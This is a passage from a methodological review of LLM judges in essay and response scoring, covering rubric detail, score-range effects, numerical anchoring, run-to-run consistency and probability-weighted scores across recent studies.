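In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open-weight judges on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American students with one overall mark from 1 to 6. DREsS has 8,487 essays by learners of English with marks for three traits, and ELLIPSE has 6,482 with marks for six. The short prompt for DREsS and ELLIPSE listed the traits and the scale, and the long prompt added the full rubric, which describes what earns each score.

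The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the judge that agreed best with people. The gap is the judge's average mark minus the human average, so a negative gap means the judge was harsher.

| Essays | Marks per essay | Kappa: short | Kappa: long | Gap: short | Gap: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | one overall | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| DREsS | three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
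| ELLIPSE | six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |

The full rubric raised kappa for all five judges on ASAP 2.0 and lowered it for all five on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, kappa fell for two judges, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one, so the large drop for Llama 3.1 70B was not typical.

The number of marks may not be the only cause of the contrast. The short prompt for ASAP 2.0 named no qualities and labelled only the ends of the scale, as "minimum" and "maximum", so the criteria appeared only in the full rubric. For the other two collections, the short prompt already named the traits. Murugadoss and colleagues found that naming a quality provided much of a rubric's benefit, so the full rubric's descriptions had less to add there. The collections also differ in who wrote the essays and what the task was.

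On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric also seems to have led the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, to give whole-number marks more often. Its exact matches with the human markers rose from 17.4% with the short prompt to 47.1% with the full rubric. The human marks are whole numbers. If the judge had also given only whole numbers with the short prompt, every mismatch would have been at least 1 point, and the average error across all essays would have been at least 0.83 points. Kucia and colleagues report 0.73, so the judge must have given some fractional marks, even though the prompt asked for whole ones. Some of the extra exact matches may therefore come from this change.

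#### Whether judges separate the traits

A judge can agree fairly well with human marks for individual traits without assessing the traits separately, because essays with good grammar also tend to have good vocabulary and organization. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), judges that gave only an overall score sometimes agreed with the human marks for a trait more closely than judges asked to score that trait.

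Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate representations of writing traits in 25 small open-weight models. They took good answers from a Taiwanese English test and had another model make each one worse in a single trait, such as grammar. For each trait, they compared a model's internal activity on the original and worsened answers to find that trait's direction. In the longer writing tasks, these directions were partly distinct.

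The researchers then pushed a model's internal activity along one direction while it scored an essay. If the grammar direction specifically controlled how the model scored grammar, pushing along it should change the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. Pushing along the direction that matched the damage had only about a 2% larger effect. The models seem to have scored mostly from a general impression of quality, as human markers sometimes do. However, this is weak evidence about the judges in commercial use, because the largest model had about 10 billion parameters and none had been trained to follow instructions.

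A judge can still give a better overall mark if it assesses each trait separately first. *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that, with Llama 2 13B on the TOEFL essays, this method reached an average kappa of 0.567, compared with 0.238 for a plain prompt.

### Generic and specific rubrics

A rubric can describe every score and still give a judge little guidance. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) presents a method developed for scoring interviews with applicants to healthcare courses, then tests it on two ASAP essay questions. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, scored each trait in a separate call. Its prompt contained the detailed ASAP rubric and three scored essays, one low, one medium and one high.

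Huynh and colleagues then replaced the rubric with a generic one that used the same wording for every trait. For one question, its top level described a response that "demonstrates a clear and consistent command of this trait". In a separate test, they kept the detailed rubric and removed the three scored essays. The table gives the average kappa across traits.

| Essay question | Full prompt | Generic rubric | No scored essays |
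|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.638 | 0.561 | 0.508 |
| Laughter | 0.663 | 0.543 | 0.503 |

The generic rubric also described every level, so these drops measure the value of specific descriptions. A drop of 0.08 to 0.12 is substantial for a judge that could still learn from example essays with scores.

Agreement fell most for traits that depend on the assignment. On the laughter question, kappa fell by 0.18 for ideas and 0.19 for organization, but by only 0.07 for conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) and 0.05 for sentence fluency. On the patience question, the generic rubric slightly improved agreement on conventions. These results, like those of Yamauchi and colleagues, are consistent with the idea that a written criterion helps most when the judge could not have guessed it.

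On both questions, removing the scored essays worsened results more than making the rubric generic. Scored essays show how strictly people used the scale, which even a detailed description can leave unclear. In the interview experiments, judges tended to score too high, and adding low-, medium- and high-scoring examples, one of each, raised kappa from 0.215 to 0.363 on one question. Using only high-scoring or only low-scoring examples worked less well.

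### How much the rubric matters compared with other instructions

Newer models don't all respond to a rubric the same way. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. They varied three parts of the prompt and tried all 27 combinations with each model.

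- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric for the assignment.
- **Calibration:** nothing, information about how the marks were distributed (for example, that about 25% of essays get a First, the top grade), or that information plus a warning that language models bunch their marks near the average.
- **Scoring strategy:** give a mark directly, assess content, evidence and clarity first, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for it before picking a mark.

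The amount of rubric detail explained 57% of the variation in error between the 27 prompts for Gemini, but no significant share for GPT or Claude. Scoring strategy explained 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude, and calibration explained another 24% for Claude. These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%, and with only 27 prompts per judge, the analysis could have missed a modest effect of rubric detail for GPT and Claude.

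A large share of the variation also doesn't mean that more detail made Gemini more accurate. The next table shows the best and worst combinations at each university, with error measured as root mean squared error in percentage marks.

| University | Naive baseline | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.95 | Gemini, full rubric | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric | 10.94 |
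| B | 11.44 | GPT, full rubric | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric | 13.89 |
| C | 7.02 | Gemini, no rubric | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric | 10.19 |

Gemini's best result at University A came from a prompt with the full rubric, but so did its worst result at University B. At University C, neither the best nor the worst prompt included a rubric.

The winning prompt at University C, however, included the distribution of marks and the warning about bunching as well as the score range. A judge given the information that a quarter of essays get a First can roughly place the cutoff for that grade without a description of first-class work. The rubric and the calibration may therefore partly replace each other.

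The naive baseline gives every essay the average human mark. Corsi and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that a prompt with a larger error than this "actively destroys signal". The baseline already contains the right average, which the judge is not given. A judge that ranked every essay perfectly but marked each one 10 points too low would have an error of 10. That is larger than the baseline's error at University A, but adding 10 points to every mark would correct it.

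The reported differences between the best and worst combinations are probably also overstated. Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst using the same essays on which they report the errors, only about 50 per university, so some combinations probably came first or last by luck. They have reserved another 611 essays for a later test. The best and worst combinations at each university used different models, so the prompt can't account for the whole difference.

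### Why a detailed rubric can lower agreement

Yoshida suggests that Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with more detailed rubrics because long prompts make some models less accurate or less likely to follow instructions, but length alone explains this poorly. Even with the full rubric, Gemini's prompts were fairly short, averaging about 1,010 tokens, compared with 516 without a rubric. In Kucia and colleagues' experiment, a long rubric helped every judge on ASAP 2.0, including one with only 8 billion parameters.

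Kucia and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same call. In Huynh and colleagues' interview experiments, kappa rose from 0.363 to 0.533 when nine criteria were scored in separate calls instead of one, although they also cleaned up the transcripts and chose new examples for each criterion. These results show that scoring many traits together is difficult, but they don't show that describing the traits makes it harder. Interference between traits also can't explain Yoshida's result, because Gemini gave only one overall mark.

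A change in severity explains more of the evidence. As the rubric became more detailed, Gemini 1.5 Flash's marks rose and moved further from the experts'. Kucia and colleagues' judges were too harsh on average in all 15 combinations of judge and essay collection. When the full rubric made a judge less harsh, kappa rose in every case but one, where it stayed the same. Kappa fell in every case where the rubric made the judge harsher.

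The figures for Llama 3.1 70B allow a closer check, because kappa combines how well a judge ranks the essays with how it uses the scale:

κ = 2rσⱼσₕ / (σⱼ² + σₕ² + d²)

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks, σⱼ and σₕ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and d is the average gap between the two sets. Kucia and colleagues report everything in the formula except r, so r can be calculated for each trait and then averaged. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over two parts of each collection.

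| Essays | Kappa: short | Kappa: long | Correlation: short | Correlation: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DREsS | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The full rubric barely changed how closely the judge's marks followed human marks on any of the three collections. The gain on ASAP 2.0 and the losses on the trait marks came almost entirely from how the judge used the scale. This result is expected if level descriptions mainly move the cutoffs between scores.

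For cohesion, one of the ELLIPSE traits, kappa fell from 0.566 to 0.412 as the average gap grew from −0.12 to −0.55. Correcting every mark for the average gap would bring kappa to about 0.58 with either prompt. For grammar, the judge became slightly less harsh with the full rubric, but kappa still fell from 0.203 to 0.163 because the marks bunched more closely together, which adding a constant would not correct.

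This calculation covers only one judge, and it doesn't explain why the descriptions made the judge harsher on some essays and more generous on others. Interference between traits could be partly why. Kucia and colleagues also note that their prompts left out the writers' age and first language. Human markers often make allowances for these, while an LLM judge given a description of good grammar may apply it as it would to a native speaker's essay.

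The same model can also be too generous in one study and too harsh in another. Llama 3.1 405B was among the judges that scored interviews too generously for Huynh and colleagues, but it marked essays too harshly for Kucia and colleagues. Different models can also vary in strictness when they share a rubric. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found differences in average severity of up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Comparing a judge's marks with human ones can reveal the problem quickly. On ELLIPSE, Kucia and colleagues usually needed only five essays to detect that a judge was too harsh on a trait.

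## Experiments that change only the score range

A 4 on a range of 0 to 5 is 80% of the way up, and so is an 8 on a range of 0 to 10. If a judge formed a fixed opinion of a text and then expressed it on whatever range the prompt stated, its scores on different ranges would agree after rescaling. Researchers can test this by keeping the text, the judge and the criteria the same and changing only the range. They then convert each score to its position in its range:

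rescaled score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

### The same texts on three common ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLM judges score 5,497 items on ranges of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The judges could give fractional scores on all three ranges, so a wider range did not allow finer distinctions. The prompts named criteria for each task, and the MT-Bench prompt also labelled bands of scores from "Poor" to "Excellent". The experiment therefore tests how much the range matters when a judge has some guidance.

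Li and colleagues measured agreement between ranges with the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike a Pearson correlation, counts a constant shift. For n texts and k ranges, it is

ICC = (MSₜ − MSₑ) / (MSₜ + (k − 1)MSₑ + (k/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ))

MSₜ measures how much the scores vary between texts, MSᵣ how much the average score varies between ranges, and MSₑ the remaining variation. Suppose a judge's scores for three texts rescale to 40, 60 and 80 on one range and to 50, 70 and 90 on another. MSₜ is then 800, MSᵣ is 150 and MSₑ is 0, so the ICC is 800 / 900, or 0.89.

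An earlier study, *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), also compared scales. Li and colleagues describe it as relying on Pearson correlations, but for this comparison it used Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike Pearson correlation, detects a shift in scores. The judges' scores from 1 to 5 agreed better with their own scores from 1 to 10 than with their own ratings on a five-step scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Their yes-or-no verdicts agreed poorly with their scores from 1 to 10.

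The table gives the ICC across all three of Li and colleagues' ranges for three of their judges.

| Benchmark | Task | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| ToxiGen | toxicity | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| MoralChoice | moral decisions | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness of answers | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
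| SummEval | quality of summaries | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| MT-Bench | quality of chatbot answers | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

The judges came close to the ideal on sentence similarity, toxicity and moral decisions. Agreement was lower on SummEval and MT-Bench, where quality is more open to interpretation, but how much lower depended heavily on the judge.

Factors other than the range probably caused some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and did not report how well two runs on the same range agreed, so the figures include ordinary randomness. Their printed prompts for MT-Bench, SummEval and TruthfulQA also have "0–5" or "0 to 5" in the instructions but placeholders for the minimum and maximum in the last line. If only the placeholders changed, the judges received conflicting ranges on these three benchmarks, where agreement was weakest.

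### Which range agrees best with people

Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three ranges. Li and colleagues compared the students' average scores with the six judges' averages. Agreement was highest on 0 to 5 (ICC 0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). The average gap between students and judges varied less, from 11.1% of the range on 0 to 5 to 12.2% on 0 to 10.

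| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 5 range performed best on four benchmarks, but 0 to 10 was best on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 on STS-B. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

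The low ICCs at the bottom of the table also don't mean that the judges' scores were far from people's. On the 0 to 5 range, the average gap was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the range) than on STS-B (10.2%). Like Krippendorff's alpha, an ICC is lower when the texts are similar in quality.

The students also switched ranges, and this may account for much of the drop in their agreement with the LLM judges on the 0 to 10 range. Agreement among the six men was 0.904 on the 0 to 5 range and 0.836 on the 0 to 10 range, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The men's agreement with the LLM judges fell by 0.088 and the women's by 0.026. The LLM judges agreed with one another slightly better on the 0 to 10 range. A few men using the 0 to 10 range unusually could have produced this pattern, so the result is weak evidence that LLM judges handle that range badly.

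Other results suggest that no range is best for every judge and task. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests ranges of 1 to 5, 0 to 9 and 1 to 100 with four small open-weight judges. For English-to-German translations, Llama and Qwen agreed best with people on 0 to 9, while Gemma did best on 1 to 100. For English grammar corrections, Llama and Gemma did best on 1 to 5.

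Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat 0 to 5 as a default. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) adopted it because recent work had reported it as the "best-aligned discrete scale" for agreement between people and LLM judges. Li and colleagues' results don't establish that 0 to 5 is the best discrete scale, because their raters could give fractional scores.

### Thirteen ranges

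Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested a wider and stranger set of ranges. Six were conventional, starting at 0 and ending at 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 or 1,000. The other seven included −5 to 2, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.74 to 1.48. They instructed the judge to evaluate an answer for "correctness, completeness, and quality" and return one number between the minimum and maximum. They did not describe any of the scores, so their prompt was much closer to a range-only prompt than Li and colleagues' prompts.

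In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote 2,284 answers and judged them using thirteen score ranges. When all scores were rescaled to 0 to 100, 14.2% of those from the other twelve ranges differed from the 0 to 5 scores by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain this, since whole scores from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after rescaling and rounding to the nearest one moves a score by at most 10 points.

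The unusual ranges raised the average share of scores that moved by more than 10 points. That share was 24.0% on 0.74 to 1.48, while the published counts give 9.6% for 0 to 10 and 10.7% for 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not report a second run on 0 to 5, so it is unclear how many scores would have moved without a change of range.

Even switching between common ranges can change the average score. On Arena-Hard, a set of challenging open-ended prompts, the average rescaled score was 97.4 on 0 to 5 and 93.3 on both 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. A developer who changed the range between two tests might mistake that drop for a decline in the model's performance.

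Kim and colleagues also found that 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that need judgment, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. This fits Li and colleagues' finding, but the size of the gap depends on how Kim and colleagues classified IFEval. They counted it as a judgment task, although a program can often check the explicit instructions it tests, such as a required length. IFEval had the highest rate of any benchmark, at 26.0%, so moving it to the other group would narrow the gap to 17.9% against 14.6%.

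The range had much less effect on how the models ranked. GPT-5-mini judged answers from eight models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on Arena-Hard. The ranking was identical on all six ranges tested, even for pairs of models only about 2 points apart on 0 to 5.

Comparing scores from different ranges is riskier. GPT-4o-mini beat Gemma 3 12B on Arena-Hard with every score range, but its average of 67.2 on the 0 to 10 range was lower than Gemma's 69.3 on the 0 to 5 range.

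### Numerical anchors

Kim and colleagues attribute the largest shifts to numerical anchors, numbers that a judge tends to return regardless of where the range starts and ends. (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* uses the term differently, for the influence of an earlier score shown to the judge.) To find these anchors, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on more ranges. The table shows how often its scores moved by more than 10 points from its scores on the 0 to 100 range, and which score it gave most often.

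| Range | Moved by more than 10 | Most common score | Share of answers | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 15.9% | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

When the score range was 6.0 to 7.0, GPT-5-mini usually gave 7.0, the maximum. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, it still gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Rescaled to 0–100, a 7.0 is 100 on the first range but 80 on the second, a 20-point drop that may not reflect any change in how the model assessed the answer.

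Score ranges with awkward decimal endpoints don't always cause trouble. On 1.3 to 2.04, the judge's most common score was the maximum, and its other common score, 2.0, rescaled to 95. A preference for round numbers also cannot explain every anchor, because 4.6 is no rounder than 4.7. The 59.2% for the range with the 4.6 anchor is less certain than the 81.5% below it, because 4.6 is exactly 10 points below the top after rescaling, and whether it counts depends on small details of the calculation.

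Judges favour certain numbers on conventional ranges too. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that a judge using a range of 1 to 100 mostly gave scores between 70 and 100. The judge gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores, and its scores peaked at round numbers such as 60, 70 and 80.

#### Where the anchors come from

Sato and colleagues attribute this clustering of scores to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They compared four models before and after that training. On a range of 0 to 9, the raw models' scores were spread out, while the trained models' scores clustered around 8, even when human scores were distributed quite differently from one set of translations to another. The clustering was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala.

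A wider spread of scores does not make a model a better judge, though. The trained models usually agreed more closely with people despite their anchors, and Sato and colleagues suggest that the raw models' scores may have been spread out partly because those models followed the instructions poorly and answered at random.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured judges' preferences for particular numbers without giving them any text to grade. They asked five small judges for random numbers within a range and recorded the probability of each number. Llama leaned towards the highest numbers and Gemma towards both ends of the range. The preferences changed when the researchers changed the range or put the judging task before the request.

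The judge's scores were then corrected for bias toward certain numbers. For example, if a judge asked for a random number from 0 to 4 picks 4 with a probability of 0.6, instead of the 0.2 expected by chance, the correction makes a 4 less likely when the judge scores a text. When the request for a random number included the judging task, the correction raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores for the coherence of summaries from 0.344 to 0.380.

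The correction barely improved the scores for the helpfulness of chatbot answers, raising the correlation from 0.130 to 0.138. That prompt described all five scores, yet four of the five judges still gave most answers a 3, while people gave more 4s than any other score. Describing the scores is evidently not enough to make a weak judge use the whole range. The judges also rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the many 3s seem to have had another cause.

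#### When anchors change the order of texts

Anchors can affect more than the average score. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the scale at five whole-number scores but changed the number it started from. The prompt defined the criterion, the coherence of news summaries. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores.

| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
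|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The judges must have ranked the summaries differently or given more of them the same score. On the 2 to 6 range, Llama gave a large share of the summaries a 4, so its scores did little to distinguish them.

On BiGGen Bench, the same change of range made almost no difference. Llama's correlation stayed between 0.336 and 0.361, and Qwen's between 0.489 and 0.517. The dataset's question-specific criteria might explain this stability, but Fujinuma doesn't print the prompt for that test or say whether it included the criteria.

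#### Which judges are steadier

Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, using answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Stronger judges generally scored more consistently across the two ranges. GPT-5.4 gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one about 93% of the time, counting ties as half, and 12.7% of its scores changed by more than 10 points between ranges. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 70% and 99.1%.

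There were exceptions in both directions. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well (89%), but 94.0% of its scores changed. Only 15.7% of Qwen3 8B's scores changed, compared with 22.7% of GPT-5-mini's.

The language of the prompt also mattered. With English instructions, 28.8% of GPT-5-mini's scores on Arena-Hard moved by more than 10 points on the 0.74 to 1.48 score range. With Korean instructions for judging the same English answers, 53.8% did.

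Few people would ask a judge for a score between 0.74 and 1.48, let alone between 6.2 and 7.2, so these figures greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use. The odd ranges are more useful as a stress test. A judge's training data probably included many marks out of 5, 10 or 100, which it can use to interpret the top score on those scales, but it has no such examples for a top score of 7.2.

### Giving the maximum score a meaning

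Kim and colleagues then tried two ways to make GPT-5-mini's scores more consistent. First, they listed every score it could give, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. Second, they added an instruction to give the maximum to "a fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum to a completely incorrect one and intermediate scores to partially correct ones. They call this second method Explicit Max, although it also covers the minimum and intermediate scores.

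The table shows how many scores on 6.2 to 7.2 differed by more than 10 points from those on 0 to 5.

| Benchmark | Task | Plain prompt | List of scores | Explicit Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME | competition mathematics | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA | expert science questions | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
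| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | open-ended prompts | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The single sentence added in Explicit Max removed most of the large disagreements on mathematics, science and coding. The list of possible scores helped much less. The judge gave the maximum score to 65.4% of the GPQA answers with Explicit Max, compared with 21.9% with the list. The list's smaller effect suggests that the judge's main problem was not knowing when to give a score such as 7.2, rather than failing to notice that it could.

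This is some of the most direct evidence for the idea behind Liu and colleagues' 2023 claim. The added sentence only tied scores to levels of quality, without defining any of the three qualities the plain prompt already named, and it made the judge much more consistent across ranges.

But the MATH-500 figure may overstate the improvement. Kim and colleagues report two averages for GPT-5-mini's answers when scored from 0 to 5: 86.5 in their main results and 97.8 in the comparison of eight models. With Explicit Max, the judge gave the top score to 95.4% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 86.5. The plain and improved results may therefore come from different sets of answers. The AIME and GPQA results don't have this problem, and they also show a large improvement.

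On Arena-Hard, 71.6% of scores still differed by more than 10 points. The comparison itself could be part of the reason, because the 0 to 5 scores apparently came from the plain prompt. If the word "perfect" made the judge stricter, its scores would move away from the old ones even if the judge had become more consistent.

One way to avoid this is to compare how often the judge gave the maximum score on different ranges, using only scores given with Explicit Max.

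| Benchmark | 6.2 to 7.2 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 0.74 to 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| GPQA | 65.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| IFEval | 37.3% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 24.2% | 35.2% | 63.3% |

The share hardly changed on AIME, but on Arena-Hard it ranged from 24.2% to 63.3% for the same answers, so the judge was still inconsistent there.

The most likely explanation is that "a fully correct, perfect answer" has a clear meaning for a competition problem with a known solution but means very little for an open-ended request. If someone asks for advice on planning a career change, the judge has to decide what a perfect reply would contain, and the score range can still influence that decision. The judges in Yamauchi and colleagues' study did well with descriptions of only the lowest and highest scores, but those descriptions were specific to each question.

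## Whether a judge gives the same score twice

Measuring how much a judge's scores vary on their own requires repeated runs with the same text, prompt and settings. Experiments that vary the score range cannot show this. If Liu and colleagues are right about missing guidelines, scores from a judge without guidelines should vary more between runs than scores from a judge that has them.

Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 repeated judgments in this way, but all their prompts stated criteria. In at least two, the prompts also described what earns each score or band of scores. The results therefore show how inconsistent judges are with guidelines, but can't show how much inconsistency leaving guidelines out would add.

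### Three runs with the same prompt

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on three tasks. On SummaC, each judge gave a summary 0 if it was factually consistent with its source and 1 if not. On SummEval, it scored news summaries from 1 to 5 for four qualities, one at a time. On MT-Bench, it picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. The temperature was 0.6, so some variation was likely.

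The SummaC prompt listed five kinds of inconsistency, such as invented facts and wrong names. The SummEval prompts briefly defined each quality and gave three steps, but did not describe the score levels. The MT-Bench prompt for general questions named six qualities, including helpfulness and accuracy. The mathematics prompt named correctness and helpfulness and supplied a reference answer.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs and the accuracy of the SummaC verdicts against human labels. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

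| Judge | SummaC: alpha | MT-Bench: alpha | SummaC accuracy: one run | Majority of three | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

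On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen3 judges were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency, even though the prompt defined fluency in terms of grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. Alpha may overstate the inconsistency in fluency scores if most of the summaries were fluent and got the same score.

Adding ten labelled examples to the prompt did not help on SummaC, and alpha fell for all three judges by at most about 0.01. The examples may not have clarified the vaguest part of the prompt, which counted missing "key points" as an inconsistency. Almost every summary leaves something out, so the judge still had to decide which points were key.

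Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling, which makes a judge repeat its answer, lowers accuracy. The evidence for that is weak, because accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which for each judge was no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

### Ten ratings of the same response

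Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B (a model trained to grade text), gave their most frequent score for a response only 70% to 80% of the time. The least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

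The chance that two runs agree is even lower than these figures. If a judge gives a response an 8 on 75% of runs and a 7 on the rest, two runs agree 62.5% of the time.

A missing rubric cannot explain this, because the prompts described every score on both ranges, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. But a single rubric covered seven qualities, including helpfulness, honesty and safety, without specifying how much each should count. On the longer range, the upper levels differed mainly in their adjectives, with 7 described as "strong", 8 as "very good" and 9 as "excellent". The printed prompt for that range also includes two instructions to return a whole number from 1 to 5. If the researchers used it as printed, the judges had conflicting instructions, though their high scores suggest they mostly followed the ten descriptions.

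Scores bunched near the top of the 1 to 10 range. The dataset's preferred responses often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. These high scores leave little room to distinguish between responses, though many of the responses may have deserved them.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4's choice of the better response in each pair. The table shows the results for two judges.

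| Judge | Range | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer range reduced ties for both judges, but it helped only Llama. InternLM's correct and incorrect choices each rose by about 17 to 18 percentage points, so its additional decisions were no better than chance.

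### Averaging scores and weighting them by probability

A judge that returns only whole numbers can still provide a finer score. Just before it writes a number, the model has assigned a probability to every possible next token. *G-Eval* (2023) introduced a way to use these probabilities for LLM judges, by weighting each score s by its probability p(s):

weighted score = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

Both sums run over every score in the range. Dividing by the total probability corrects for any probability the model gives to tokens that are not scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes this step. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the weighting with a GPT-4o judge and a range of 0 to 100, but the formula printed in the paper omits the division. With that formula, a score would be 10% too low if 10% of the probability fell on other tokens.

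Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to its possible scores for two answers, C and D.

| Answer | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.2 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.7 |

The most likely score is 8 for both answers, but C has the higher weighted score. If the judge drew one score for each answer at random from these probabilities, C would score higher about half the time, the answers would tie 41% of the time, and D would score higher about 10% of the time.

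Averaging many runs gives nearly the same result as weighting scores by their token probabilities, and it also works when those probabilities aren't available. G-Eval used 20 runs per answer with GPT-4. With that many, answer C would have the higher average more than 99% of the time. The error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

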